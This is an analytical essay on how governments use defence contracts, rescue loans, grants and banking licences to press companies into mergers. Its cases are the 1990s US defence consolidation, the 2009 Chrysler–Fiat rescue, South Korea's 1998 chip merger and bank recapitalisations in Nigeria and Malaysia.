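The third instrument was a more favorable antitrust review. The Pentagon could not approve mergers itself. In 1992 the Federal Trade Commission had gone to court and stopped the ammunition maker Alliant Techsystems from buying a competitor's ordnance business. After the dinner, the Pentagon became more active in giving the antitrust agencies its views on deals. The agencies gave weight to those views because the Pentagon, as the customer, would pay any higher prices. In 1997 the commission let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas without conditions. Companies still needed clearance, so this fell well short of an antitrust waiver.

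### Would the companies have merged anyway?

Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, thinks the dinner usually gets far too much credit for setting off the wave of mergers that left the Pentagon with five giant suppliers. Defence companies were already under pressure from foreign competition, financial engineering and falling budgets, and other American industries were consolidating too.

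Part of the argument is that the industry had become so dependent on defence that its companies were going to be in trouble when the budget fell, whatever Perry said. Defence spending grew by 40% between 1980 and 1985, while many manufacturers were losing commercial business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 537 industries and found that the number selling at least a tenth of their output, directly or indirectly, for defence rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985.

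Some companies had started to leave before the dinner. General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in November 1992, and Lockheed announced its purchase of General Dynamics' fighter aircraft business the following month.

The timing of the wider wave is harder for Mullins to explain. In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) tracked the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending. The share stayed roughly constant for nine years, although total spending had been falling since the second half of the 1980s, and then started to rise quickly in 1994, the year after the dinner. It went from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

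This doesn't prove that the dinner caused the mergers. Companies may have waited to see whether the cuts were permanent, and large deals take time to arrange. The top-five share can also miss consolidation when one big contractor buys a division from another, as Martin Marietta did. Most likely, falling orders made many mergers inevitable, while the Pentagon's encouragement made them happen sooner and made the larger ones easier to attempt. Mullins concedes that the policy may have sped up consolidation and prevented some necessary antitrust scrutiny.

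### What the Pentagon lost as a buyer

Carril and Duggan also studied how the mergers affected the Pentagon's purchasing. Because budgets and procurement rules were changing too, comparing contracts before and after the mergers would not have isolated their effect. The study instead used the fact that the same merger affected some product markets much more than others.

A common measure of market concentration adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If two companies with 10% each merge, the measure rises by 200 points, because 20² is 400 and 10² + 10² is 200. If one company has 20% of a market and its partner has none, their merger adds nothing. So a merger of two large contractors might make the market for one type of equipment much more concentrated without changing the concentration of another.

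Carril and Duggan applied this idea to contract records from 1985 to 2001, focusing on a few very large mergers such as Northrop's purchase of Grumman. They estimated that a merger between two companies that each had 10% of the market would raise the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share spent through cost-plus contracts by 5 points. They also ran the same analysis on a merger that regulators had blocked and on several imaginary ones, and the results supported their findings.

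More surprisingly, they found no significant increase in costs. Spending and the number of contract changes and terminations all fell in the markets that became more concentrated, relative to the others. For major weapons programmes, they compared merged and unmerged contractors. The estimated effect of merging was slightly positive for cost levels and slightly negative for cost growth, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

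Their explanation is that the Pentagon remained a powerful buyer. It was often the only customer, and a company that overcharged on one programme had to return to it for the next. This is plausible, but if the mergers also let the remaining competitors charge more, costs would have risen in both groups of weapons and the comparison would not detect it. The results also provide little evidence, at least for major weapons, of the large savings that were supposed to justify the restructuring payments.

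By 1998 the Pentagon had decided that consolidation could go too far. In July 1997 Lockheed Martin, formed by a merger in 1995, had agreed to buy Northrop Grumman. In March 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop the deal with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned it that July. One concern was that Lockheed would own both the aircraft and much of the radar and electronic equipment inside them, so its remaining competitors would depend on it for essential parts.

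The Pentagon's change of mind makes sense for a buyer. Going from ten suppliers to five reduces overheads and still leaves alternatives, but going from three to two makes it much harder to threaten either one with the loss of its orders, because the other may lack the factories or expertise to replace it. Each merger a government brings about through its contracts therefore weakens its leverage over the suppliers that remain. Farley ran into a similar problem in 1934, when he cancelled an entire industry's contracts and needed the companies back within three months.

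### Choosing the partner or shrinking the market

Brown had a particular pair of airlines in mind for the central route, while Perry let defence companies choose their own partners. In March 1994 Martin Marietta agreed to buy Grumman for $55 a share, but Northrop outbid it with an offer of $62. Grumman's shareholders received nearly 13% more because the Pentagon had not decided in advance who should own the company. Western Air Express, by contrast, had nobody else to negotiate with if it wanted the central route.

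Suppliers in a shrinking market also have alternatives to merging. General Dynamics stayed independent as a smaller company by selling its missile, fighter and space businesses to three different buyers and concentrating on tanks and submarines.

Naming the partner gives the government more control over the outcome but also more legal risk. Brown could produce almost exactly the airline map he wanted, but only by choosing the winners before the auction, which the Court of Claims later condemned. Perry's budget forecast gave excluded companies much less to challenge, but the Pentagon could not decide where the mergers would stop, and it had to support a lawsuit when one merger went further than it liked.

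### Buybacks and executive pay in 2026

The US government has recently used its position as a customer to intervene in decisions that companies normally make themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that President Trump told defence contractors to stop buying back their own shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. The $17,500 pay cap of 1934 is a precedent, although Congress imposed it by statute. The Pentagon has also blacklisted the AI developer Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

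Boards decide on buybacks and pay, as they do on mergers, so these demands show that officials are willing to use contracts to influence how a company is run. They are much weaker evidence that the same pressure could force a merger, because a company that stops a buyback keeps the money and its owners lose relatively little.

Suppose a contractor would lose 50 if the Pentagon stopped buying from it. By the calculation for a board's choice, if giving up buybacks would cost its owners 1, the board should comply when it sees more than a 2% chance that the Pentagon will carry out the threat. If merging would cost them 15, the board should agree only when that chance exceeds 30%. A contractor might therefore accept restrictions on buybacks almost immediately and still refuse to merge.

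## What can a government demand of a company that needs its money?

Unlike a supplier that loses a government contract and can look for other customers, a company that is about to run out of cash and can no longer borrow from banks has nobody else to ask if the government turns it down. Chrysler was in that position in 2009, when the US Treasury gave it 30 days to complete an alliance with Italy's Fiat. South Korea's government had gone further ten years earlier with the LG group, which had not asked for a rescue. Banks froze LG's credit until it agreed to give up its chipmaker to a competitor.

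### From loan guarantees to bridge loans

The US government had rescued Chrysler once before, under a 1979 law. It guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of private loans to the company, on condition that workers, banks, suppliers and others contributed roughly $2 billion in concessions and new finance. Chrysler kept its shareholders, its chief executive and its independence, and it repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early. Congress had written the main conditions into the law, so Chrysler knew what it had to do to get the money.

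US car sales fell 18% in 2008, and by December both Chrysler and General Motors (GM) were close to running out of cash. The House of Representatives passed a bill to lend them $14 billion, but the Senate blocked it the next day. The Bush administration then turned to the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a fund that Congress had created that October to buy bad assets from financial institutions. It was doubtful whether a carmaker counted as a financial institution. According to the *September Oversight Report* (2009) by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to watch over the fund, the law was ambiguous enough that nobody had mounted an effective challenge.

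Because the Senate had refused to pass the bill, officials could write the terms themselves, although they took many of them from the negotiations over it. Chrysler received a $4 billion bridge loan and GM one of up to $13.4 billion. By 17 February 2009 each company had to submit a plan to become financially viable. The government defined viability as having a "positive net value" after all current and future costs, and being able to repay the loan in full. The companies also had to aim to swap two-thirds of their unsecured debt for shares, cut labour costs, and reach new agreements with unions, dealers and suppliers by the end of March.

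The viability test depended on forecasts, so it left a lot to the officials' judgement. GM expected its share of the US market to shrink by 0.3 percentage points a year until 2014. The team President Obama appointed to review the plans calculated that GM had been losing 0.7 points a year for three decades. After five years the difference comes to two points, or about 200,000 cars a year in a market of ten million, which can easily determine whether a plan passes.

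### The decisions of 30 March

The Obama administration rejected GM's and Chrysler's plans on 30 March 2009. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration New Path to Viability for GM & Chrysler* (2009), GM received enough working capital to operate for 60 days while it wrote a tougher plan. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, stepped down, and the company set out to replace most of its directors. The government was still only a lender, with no vote on who ran GM, but GM needed more government money within weeks.

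Chrysler got harsher terms because officials had concluded that it could not survive alone. It had 30 days to reach a final agreement with Fiat and win the support of its lenders and workers. If it succeeded, the government would consider lending it up to $6 billion more. If it failed and had no other viable partner, the government would lend it no more money.

In February Chrysler had described three options: continuing alone with $11 billion of government loans, forming an alliance with Fiat, or closing in an orderly bankruptcy. Its managers recommended continuing with the stand-alone plan while pursuing an alliance. The government refused to fund the stand-alone plan, which left only Fiat or closure. Although formally a conditional offer of money, this was a threat by the four degrees of coercion, because the company would have failed if it had refused.

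The government did not necessarily force Fiat on an unwilling board. Chrysler had been looking for a partner since 2007. Its talks with Nissan had collapsed, and by January 2009 Fiat was the only candidate left. Chrysler (2009) issued a statement in the name of its chief executive, Bob Nardelli, welcoming the government's support for the alliance, but he needed the government's cash within a month and was unlikely to complain.

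The U.S. government did not use its loans to make GM and Chrysler merge. Officials who wanted a single large carmaker would have struggled to find a better opportunity, because both companies depended on the same lender. Chrysler's managers thought a merger was the best option for the American industry, but GM had taken it "off the table" in November 2008. Chrysler asked again in early January, after both companies had signed for Treasury loans, and GM still wasn't interested. Obama's auto team later told the Congressional Oversight Panel that it had not discouraged the merger and that each company had made its own decision.

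Fiat also needed persuading, and it was in a much stronger position than Chrysler because it could walk away. It contributed technology and access to its distribution network but no cash. Chrysler's February plan gave Fiat a 35% stake, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Resolution and Restructuring*. Officials objected that Fiat might gain a majority before Chrysler had repaid the taxpayers, so Fiat accepted 20% and the right to earn the other 15% later.

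### Who got what from the bankruptcy sale

Chrysler reached agreements with Fiat, its main union and its largest lenders by the deadline. The remaining obstacle was a group of investors who rejected the government's offer of $2 billion in cash for all $6.9 billion of Chrysler's senior secured loans. The group held about 30% of these loans, which gave the lenders first claim on nearly all of the company's assets.

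Chrysler therefore filed for bankruptcy on 30 April and used section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows a bankrupt company to sell its assets with a judge's approval. Fiat set up a new company to buy almost everything Chrysler needed to make cars. The new company paid the old one $2 billion, financed by government loans, and the old company passed the money to its secured lenders, who received about 29 cents for each dollar they had lent. Most of the other debts stayed with the old company, which had nothing left to pay them.

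The new company was not bankrupt, so it could give its shares to anyone it chose. The largest block went to a trust that paid for the health care of retired members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) union. Chrysler had owed the trust about $8 billion, and the trust accepted shares and a $4.6 billion note instead.

| Owner | Share at the sale | Planned share once Fiat met its targets |
|---|---|---|
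| UAW health trust | 67.69% | 55% |
| Fiat | 20% | 35% |
| US Treasury | 9.85% | 8% |
| Canada and Ontario | 2.46% | 2% |

Control of Chrysler did not match share ownership. The trust could choose only one of the nine directors, while Fiat chose three, the US Treasury four and Canada one. Fiat's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, also became chief executive of the company.

Fiat could earn its extra 15% in three steps of 5%. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative* (2009), the targets included building a car in the US that got 40 miles per gallon, opening foreign distribution networks to Chrysler, and making a new generation of engines at an American plant. The other owners' shares would shrink in proportion, so the retirees' trust would give up nearly 13 of the 15 points. In effect, the government was using mainly the retirees' shares to encourage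 investment in American factories.

Fiat met two of the targets by April 2011 and the third in January 2012. According to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2009), it also had the right to take a majority once Chrysler had dealt with its government loans. Chrysler repaid them in May 2011, and that summer Fiat went above 50% by buying out the American and Canadian governments. It bought the trust's remaining shares in January 2014. The government had forced only the 2009 alliance, and Fiat chose to make the purchases that turned it into a full merger nearly five years later.

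Chrysler's old owners, the private equity firm Cerberus and the German carmaker Daimler, lost their entire stakes, and Daimler agreed to pay $600 million into Chrysler's pension funds. Merging and refusing to merge were both worth close to zero to the owners, since the company would have closed without government money. The serious resistance came from the lenders.

### Why the objecting lenders lost

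JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs held about 70% of the secured loans. Together they had received $90 billion from TARP, and some other creditors alleged that the Treasury had used this money to make them accept the offer. The allegation is plausible but hard to test, because the offer also made sense to any lender who expected a liquidation to raise less than $2 billion.

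Three Indiana public funds, two of them pension funds, fought the sale in court. Secured lenders are normally repaid before unsecured creditors, but these lenders were getting 29 cents on the dollar while the UAW trust, an unsecured creditor, received a large note and most of the shares. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Indiana State Police Pension Trust (2009) said unsecured creditors received over $20 billion in value, and called section 363 a "side door" around the protections creditors have in an ordinary reorganisation. The funds also argued that a slower sale would have raised more money and that the Treasury had no right to spend TARP funds on a carmaker.

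The legal answer to the main complaint was that the trust had received its shares from the new company in exchange for a new labour contract, not from the old company's assets. This answer is slightly too simple, since the shares were valuable partly because the new company had bought the assets on which the lenders had first claim. But those assets would have been worth much less without a workforce or the government's loans, so it is far from obvious that the shares belonged to the lenders.

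The loan agreement was a bigger problem for the funds because the lenders had appointed an agent to act for all of them, and the agent consented to the sale. As Cravath's *Agent May Consent to a "Free-and-Clear" Sale or Credit Bid* explains, the appeals court held that a dissenting minority could not then block the sale. Among the other secured lenders, 92% had not opposed it.

The funds also ran out of time to stop the sale. The bankruptcy judge authorised it on 1 June. The appeals court paused it the next day, heard the case on 5 June and approved the sale from the bench, according to the Second Circuit's *In re Chrysler, LLC* (2009). After another brief pause, the Supreme Court declined to delay the sale, which closed on 10 June. The appeals court did not publish its full reasons until 5 August.

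The appeals court held that the funds lacked standing to challenge the use of TARP money, so it never decided whether the loans were lawful. When the funds returned to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department argued in its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* that the Bankruptcy Code forbids courts to reverse a completed sale made in good faith. In December 2009 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and had the appeal dismissed as moot, which David examines in a law journal article. This removed the ruling as a precedent, but the funds got no more money.

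The White House had promised not to reward "those who refused to sacrifice". The lenders who objected received the same 29 cents on the dollar as the other lenders, so apart from legal fees, they neither gained nor lost money by holding out.

### GM stayed independent

GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June and used the same kind of sale. The Treasury lent it another $30.1 billion and took about 61% of the new company. The Canadian and Ontario governments received about 12%, the UAW trust 17.5% and the old company's unsecured creditors 10%. The Treasury also chose 10 of the 13 directors.

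The government had far more control over GM than over Chrysler, but it did not make GM merge. Officials thought GM could recover by itself if it cut its debts, brands and factories deeply enough. So the alliance with Fiat was probably a means of keeping Chrysler alive rather than a goal in itself. The Congressional Oversight Panel complained that the Treasury never stated its objectives clearly. Officials mentioned several at various times, including protecting jobs, avoiding a disorderly collapse and improving fuel efficiency, but they did not mention reducing the number of carmakers.

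Banks that took TARP money in 2008 faced much milder conditions than the carmakers, and the Treasury did not review their business plans before funding them. The government's leverage therefore depended on how officials chose to use it as well as on how badly a company needed the money.

### South Korea's Big Deals

South Korea's government used credit to reshape whole industries. The country had needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund in December 1997, and officials blamed part of the crisis on the chaebol, large family-controlled groups that had borrowed heavily to build competing factories. The five largest (Hyundai, Samsung, Daewoo, LG and SK) accounted for nearly 30% of national output and owed about 146 trillion won in June 1998.

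The government wanted these groups to swap or merge overlapping businesses, in what became known as the Big Deals. Lee (2011), who was finance minister at the time, recalls in *The Korean Financial Crisis of 1997* that the government was nervous about leading the process openly because it might be accused of favouritism and of creating monopolies. Officials therefore asked the groups for voluntary plans, but in August 1998 they also gave them a list of ten suitable industries.

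By early October the groups had a plan for most of the industries but not for memory chips, where Hyundai Electronics and LG Semicon both wanted control. On 12 October the government threatened to force debt restructurings and closures from December. The two chipmakers then agreed to let a consultancy, Arthur D. Little, decide which should run the merged company. The winner would own 70% and the loser 30%.

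On 7 December President Kim Dae-jung brought the groups and their banks together to sign a wider agreement. The Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998) set 25 December as the deadline for deciding who would manage the chip company. If the deal failed, the banks would stop lending to "the corporation responsible for the unsatisfactory outcome" and withdraw its existing loans.

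Punishing only the company at fault made the threat more effective. If both chipmakers had faced the same penalty, each could have held out, hoping the other would give in first. Under the signed agreement, if the company that lost the consultant's assessment backed out, it alone would be penalized.

### How quickly LG gave in

The consultancy Arthur D. Little chose Hyundai in December. LG rejected the result and planned to sue the firm for an unfair assessment. According to Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999), a Dutch trade press report, LG Semicon's creditors unanimously froze new loans to the company around the end of the year and agreed to discuss calling in old ones. The president of the Commercial Bank of Korea, LG Semicon's largest creditor, openly said the reason was LG's refusal to cooperate.

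The pressure extended to the rest of the LG group, whose banks cut its credit lines. Tech Monitor reported that LG, while insisting it would not give in, had made a counterproposal in which the chipmakers' creditors would take 30% of the merged company.

LG gave in on 6 January 1999, 12 days after the deadline and roughly a week after the credit freeze. After a meeting with the president, it agreed to hand over its entire stake in LG Semicon and gave up the 30% it could have kept in the merged company. According to Tech Monitor, LG's official explanation was that it did not want to obstruct industrial restructuring.

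LG's debts explain the speed better. At the end of 1998, each of the five groups except Samsung owed more than 3.4 times its equity. If LG's creditors had demanded repayment of just a tenth of its debt, the group would have had to quickly find cash worth more than a third of its equity, at a time when other credit was scarce. LG had not asked for a rescue, but it needed its existing lenders to keep their loans in place.

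The government could pressure those lenders because it had just spent huge sums rescuing the banks and had nationalised some of them. Even before that, Lee writes, the government and others with political power had heavily influenced who ran most banks, which left managers "preoccupied with currying favor" with officials. The creditors' unanimous vote against LG is therefore weak evidence that each of them made a commercial judgement.

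LG did much better on the price. It broke off talks in January and demanded cash, a promise to keep all 9,600 workers for at least five years, and half of the gains from combining the companies, according to Computable's *LG Semicon ligt toch weer dwars* (1999). Hyundai had put those gains at $6.2 billion over five years when Arthur D. Little chose it in December, and the journalist Newlands thought Hyundai would probably have to stick to that figure. In late January the industry minister called the heads of both chipmakers to his office to make them settle, but Tech Monitor reported that he failed.

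The two sides signed a purchase agreement on 20 May for LG's 59% of LG Semicon, according to the European Commission, which cleared the merger. Hyundai paid 2.56 trillion won, according to SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*. That was about $2.2 billion, roughly double Newlands's estimate of the shares' market value. LG had to accept instalments until 2002, but Tech Monitor reported that it also got Hyundai's 5.25% stake in the telecoms company Dacom.

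Once LG had agreed to sell, the delay was no longer clearly its fault, so the threat to punish the guilty party became much weaker. Hyundai was also under pressure to complete the deal, which improved LG's bargaining position. The government had forced LG to agree to sell within days, but getting a signed contract took more than four months.

### The swap that failed

In a separate deal, Samsung would give Daewoo its new car company, Samsung Motors, in return for Daewoo's electronics business. Daewoo agreed under government pressure, according to WardsAuto's *The Short Troubled Life of Samsung Motors*. The December agreement gave the two groups just over a week to finalise a plan.

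They argued over the terms for months. In June 1999 Samsung put its car company into receivership, and by July, when Hyundai took over LG Semicon, Tech Monitor was describing the swap as collapsed. A plan to merge Samsung's and Hyundai's petrochemical businesses also failed.

The threat to withdraw credit was probably weaker against Samsung and Daewoo than against LG. Samsung had the lowest debt-to-equity ratio of the five groups, 2.76 at the end of 1998, and cut it below two by mid-1999. Daewoo's debts were more than five times its equity and still growing, so a bank that called in its loans might have brought down the group and lost most of the money. Daewoo's creditors had to take control of it in August 1999 anyway. The threat seems to work best on a company that needs its lenders but is not so deep in debt that they fear its collapse.

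### Comparing Chrysler and LG

Both governments settled on a specific merger partner, but in different ways. Chrysler found Fiat itself, and officials then refused to pay for anything except a deal with Fiat or another viable partner. The alternative meant little, because Chrysler's talks with everyone else had failed over the previous two years. South Korea's government began with an industry it considered overcrowded. Samsung was too strong to need a merger, so Hyundai and LG were left to merge with each other.

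Chrysler stood to lose everything within about a month. LG's possible loss is harder to measure because nobody knows how much lending the banks would have recalled, but the whole group's credit lines were at stake, and LG Semicon was only one of its 53 companies. The threatened loss was therefore much larger than what LG had to give up, and its board could reasonably give in even if it saw only a small chance that the banks would carry out their threat in full.

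The threat to withdraw support also had to be credible. The US government said it would stand behind GM throughout its restructuring, which made it hard to threaten GM with collapse. But it told Chrysler in writing that it would end its support if the company did not find a partner. The Bush administration had estimated that the failure of the American carmakers would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs, so Chrysler's directors might still have wondered whether Obama would let the company close. They had little reason to test the threat, since they wanted a partner and Chrysler's owners stood to lose everything either way.

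The American process gave opponents more to challenge. A judge had to approve the sale, creditors could object, and three courts dealt with the case, though very quickly. LG had no comparable order to contest. The government called the restructuring voluntary, the banks decided to freeze lending, and the consultancy chose the winner, so the only lawsuit LG announced was against the consultancy. South Korean law did place some limits on this kind of pressure. In 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled that the finance minister had acted unconstitutionally by having a bank break up the Kukje group in 1985. But that ruling came eight years after the breakup, and LG had perhaps a few weeks.

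Refusal had harsher consequences in South Korea than in the United States. LG lost access to new credit within days, whereas Chrysler's dissenting lenders got the same payment as the others and GM turned down a merger with Chrysler without any visible penalty. The difference probably reflects what each government wanted more than American restraint, because the Treasury had never asked GM to merge, while Kim's government had made the Big Deals central to its response to the crisis.

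### Subsidies to healthy companies

Governments also attach conditions to grants for companies that could manage without the money. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US government offered $39 billion to companies that built or expanded chip factories in the country. Recipients had to accept ten years of restrictions on expanding advanced chip production in China and could not spend the grants on share buybacks, but the law did not require them to merge.

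A grant gives a government less power over a healthy company, which can turn the money down and be no worse off than before. The company will accept a $10 billion grant only if meeting the conditions costs it no more than $10 billion. Suppose a chipmaker is worth $100 billion alone and its owners' stake would be worth $80 billion after a merger. The owners would lose $20 billion by merging, so a $10 billion grant would not persuade them.

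Now suppose the same company will collapse within a month unless somebody lends it $10 billion, and only the government is willing. If the company refuses the loan, its owners get nothing, so they should agree to the merger even if it leaves them with $80 billion, or only $5 billion. The loan is the same size as the grant, and the company may even repay it with interest, but the government can get far larger concessions in return because the company's whole value depends on the loan.

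A government loses this leverage over a company once another lender turns up or the company recovers. It can keep the leverage longer by paying in instalments, as the Treasury did with GM, because the company still has something to lose after the first payment. It can also pay grants in instalments and demand the money back if the recipient breaks its promises. In 2025 the US government converted grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid into shares in the company. But a healthy company can still refuse the remaining instalments if it would lose more by obeying.

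A subsidy can be more useful for persuading the healthy company in a merger, which is free to refuse, than the failing one, which may have no choice. Fiat received a fifth of Chrysler without paying cash, and South Korea's state-owned development bank later helped finance Korean Air's takeover of its struggling rival Asiana.

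## Can licences and export permissions be used to force mergers?

Licences give governments more leverage than subsidies, because a healthy company can turn down a subsidy but a bank must accept the terms of its licence to keep operating. Nigeria's central bank used its licensing power in 2004 and 2005 to reduce 89 banks to 25, without telling any of them whom to merge with. Export permissions usually matter less, because a company that loses a foreign sale can still trade at home. But a disputed export did lead to one important merger in 1919, when the US Navy persuaded General Electric (GE) not to sell its best radio transmitters to a British company. GE formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) instead.

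### Why a capital rule leads to mergers

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors suffer, so regulators require a minimum amount as a condition of the licence. On 6 July 2004 Charles Soludo, the new governor of the Central Bank of Nigeria, told the country's bankers that their minimum would rise to 25 billion naira, then about $195 million, by the end of 2005. *Consolidating the Nigerian Banking Industry to Meet the Development Challenges* (Soludo, 2004) gives the old minimum as 1 billion naira for existing banks and 2 billion for new ones, though later accounts usually give only the higher figure. Most banks had less than $10 million in capital. The largest had about $240 million, which already met the new requirement.

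A bank below the minimum could raise money from investors or merge. A bank with 5 billion naira, for example, could sell 20 billion naira of new shares or merge with four banks of its own size. Either way, its existing owners would end up with about 20% of the resulting bank. But investors didn't have enough money for every bank to raise what it needed by selling shares.

The 89 banks would have needed more than 2.2 trillion naira in total to hold 25 billion each. Euromoney's *Nigeria benefits from banking mergers and recapitalizations* (2006) reports that they raised 406 billion naira in Nigeria and over $650 million abroad, or roughly 490 billion naira altogether. That would have brought fewer than 20 banks from zero capital to 25 billion naira. Most of the smaller banks would therefore have to merge or close, whatever their owners preferred.

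The rule also gave the strong banks more bargaining power. According to a US diplomatic cable from August 2004, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2004), small banks had to find capital quickly or merge with a larger bank that could dictate more of the terms. Waiting was risky because the best partners might soon be taken.

The Central Bank of Nigeria closed the easiest ways around the rule. Its *Guidelines and Incentives on Consolidation in the Nigerian Banking Industry* (2004) counted only full mergers and takeovers, so banks with a common owner could not add up their capital and stay separate. A merged bank could not have two chairmen or two chief executives. Sellers generally had to accept shares, because paying them in cash would have used up the capital the merger was meant to build. The governor also had to approve each deal before the banks announced it, so he could veto the banks' choice of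 partners.

Officials also offered inducements, including free advisers and the prospect of tax relief. The most useful was probably an amnesty. Some banks had been sending the central bank false figures, which a merger partner would discover when it examined their books. The central bank promised not to punish past misreporting discovered this way, as long as the bank was honest during the merger.

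Soludo expected owners to resist for reasons that had little to do with money. He said some would rather have "100 percent of barely nothing" than a small part of something larger, and many valued the status of being a bank's chairman. For a board weighing a merger, this makes the loss larger than the share price suggests, which helps explain why advice and tax relief alone might not have been enough.

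Banks came under pressure well before the deadline because Soludo planned to begin withdrawing public bodies' deposits in July 2004. These made up over 20% of all bank deposits, and more than half at some banks. After 2005, only banks that met the minimum could hold public deposits or take part in the official foreign-currency auctions.

Many bankers thought Soludo would extend the deadline because closing banks would be disruptive, according to Euromoney. This was reasonable, since the central bank could hardly have closed 60 banks if they had all missed the deadline. But the large banks were expected to comply, and each merger left fewer banks to hold out together. Soludo also had a strong reason not to make exceptions. If he had given one bank an extension, the rest would have concluded that they could wait.

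### What happened to the banks that missed the deadline

Soludo's original speech mentioned the loss of public deposits and of access to currency auctions, but did not say that every bank below the minimum would close. Fourteen banks failed, according to *Successful ₦4.65 Trillion Banking Recapitalisation* (2026), a paper by the securities regulator SEC Nigeria. The other 75 became 25, which had 93.5% of the banking system's deposit liabilities, so the failed banks were mostly small.

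The central bank revoked the licences of Fortune International Bank and Triumph Bank on 16 January 2006, just over two weeks after the deadline. BusinessDay reported that the central bank had found both insolvent, so it is hard to tell what would have happened to a sound bank with less than 25 billion naira. Its owners would still have had reason to worry, because even if the bank had kept its licence, it would have lost public deposits and some of its foreign-currency business.

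Some shareholders went to court, including those of Société Générale Bank Nigeria, which owed the central bank a large debt. The central bank had agreed to forgive 80% of the debt on a condition, but revoked the bank's licence in 2006. In April 2008, more than two years after the deadline, a federal court accepted that the central bank could revoke licences but held that it should have given this bank ample time to meet the condition. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Press Statement on the Decision of the Federal High Court* (2008) explains that the bank got 30 days to complete its acquisition by another bank, and that officials decided not to appeal.

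Litigation was much harder on depositors. At the end of 2019, nearly 14 years after Fortune and Triumph closed, the deposit insurer was still holding back payments to their customers because of lawsuits over the licence revocations. Owners can challenge a licence decision in court, but a bank can't easily survive while it waits for the judgment.

### Nigeria's second capital increase

Nigeria raised the minimum again in March 2024. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Review of Minimum Capital Requirements for Commercial, Merchant and Non-Interest Banks* (2024) required 500 billion naira for an international commercial banking licence, 200 billion for a national one and 50 billion for a regional one. Banks had until 31 March 2026 to comply. They could count only what shareholders had paid for their shares, so even a bank with large retained profits might need to raise money.

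International banks needed ten times their previous minimum and national banks eight times, which are multiples similar to the one in 2004. But the naira had lost most of its value since then. At the exchange rate used in African Business' *Nigeria concludes ₦4.65 trillion bank recapitalisation programme* (2026), 200 billion naira was worth about $145 million, less than the 25 billion naira required in 2005 was worth at the time. The banks were also stronger to begin with, according to Uche Uwaleke, a finance academic whom African Business interviewed.

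The main difference for a reluctant bank in 2024 was that it could move to a lower licence, whereas the 2004 rules had set one minimum for every bank. If the central bank had set a single minimum of 200 billion naira in 2024, a bank that could raise only 60 billion would have had to merge or close. Instead it could become a regional bank, giving up some of its territory but keeping its independence. The consequences of refusing to merge were therefore much milder, and for some banks the rules became less like a threat and more like an inducement.

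By the deadline, 33 of 37 banks had complied, after raising 4.65 trillion naira, nearly three-quarters of it from domestic investors. 21st Century Chronicle's *CBN says 33 banks meet recapitalization target* describes what happened to some of the others: one had reportedly moved to a lower tier, Unity Bank was merging with Providus Bank, and Titan Bank's purchase of Union Bank was in court.

SEC Nigeria contrasts the "forced mergers" of 2005 with the voluntary investment of 2024 to 2026. The contrast is a little too flattering to the later programme, which SEC Nigeria helped to run. Investors were free to choose whether to buy bank shares, but a bank could not keep its old licence without more capital. The comparison still shows that a large increase in required capital doesn't have to produce many mergers. If banks can raise the money or accept a smaller licence, most will stay independent.

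The central bank's rule gave Providus and Unity a reason to merge, but they still needed a court's approval, which can take a long time even when both banks want the deal. Opponents challenged the merger in the Federal High Court, and the case went through the Court of Appeal to the Supreme Court. On 30 March 2026, a day before the capital deadline, one of the respondents asked the Supreme Court to use its power to approve the merger itself. Akanbi (2026), in *Nigeria*, reports that the judges unanimously approved it, partly because delay could damage depositors' confidence. Unity's shareholders would receive 3.18 naira a share, or 18 Providus shares for every 17 of their own.

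### Malaysia chose the groups first

When Soludo announced his plan, he cited Malaysia as a model, telling the bankers that the number of banks there had fallen from about 80 to about 12 within a year. Malaysia actually started with fewer institutions and took longer. The most useful lesson for another government comes from a mistake in the Malaysian process that Soludo avoided.

On 29 July 1999 Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara, announced that 21 domestic commercial banks, 25 finance companies and 12 merchant banks would merge into six groups, each led by a designated "anchor" bank. In *DAP calls for review of Bank Negara decision*, Lim Kit Siang, an opposition leader, says they had to sign preliminary agreements by the end of September and then report their progress every week. Lim supported having some larger banks but objected to the central bank's strong-arm methods.

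Bank Negara (1999) answered in August that the mergers would not weaken the banks and would help them withstand foreign competition. This did not address the main problem for owners of banks outside the six anchors, who had little hope of a good price because they already knew which group would absorb their bank.

Shareholders, executives, employees and economists complained, and Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad called for more flexibility. About three months after the announcement, the central bank relaxed its terms. Euromoney's *Central bank softens merger terms* reports that banks could now choose their partners, form more than six groups and take more time. The change came shortly before a general election, which probably gave the government another reason to compromise.

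The pressure to merge still worked under the revised programme, which had ten anchor groups. The central bank's governor, Zeti Akhtar Aziz, later said that negotiations were complete for 25 of 31 agreements but that six institutions had yet to find partners, according to FinanceAsia's *25 Malaysian banks complete merger talks*. The article also mentions a tax break for merging banks. By the end of 2001 the ten groups had absorbed 54 institutions.

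Bank Negara got the consolidation it wanted after giving up control over who merged with whom. By naming the groups, it had united the owners who expected to lose and given them a specific decision to oppose. In Nigeria, owners had to oppose a general rule, and those with strong banks could expect to benefit from it. The Malaysian owners also had only two months to sign, compared with 18 in Nigeria, so the short deadline may have caused some of the anger directed at the choice of groups.

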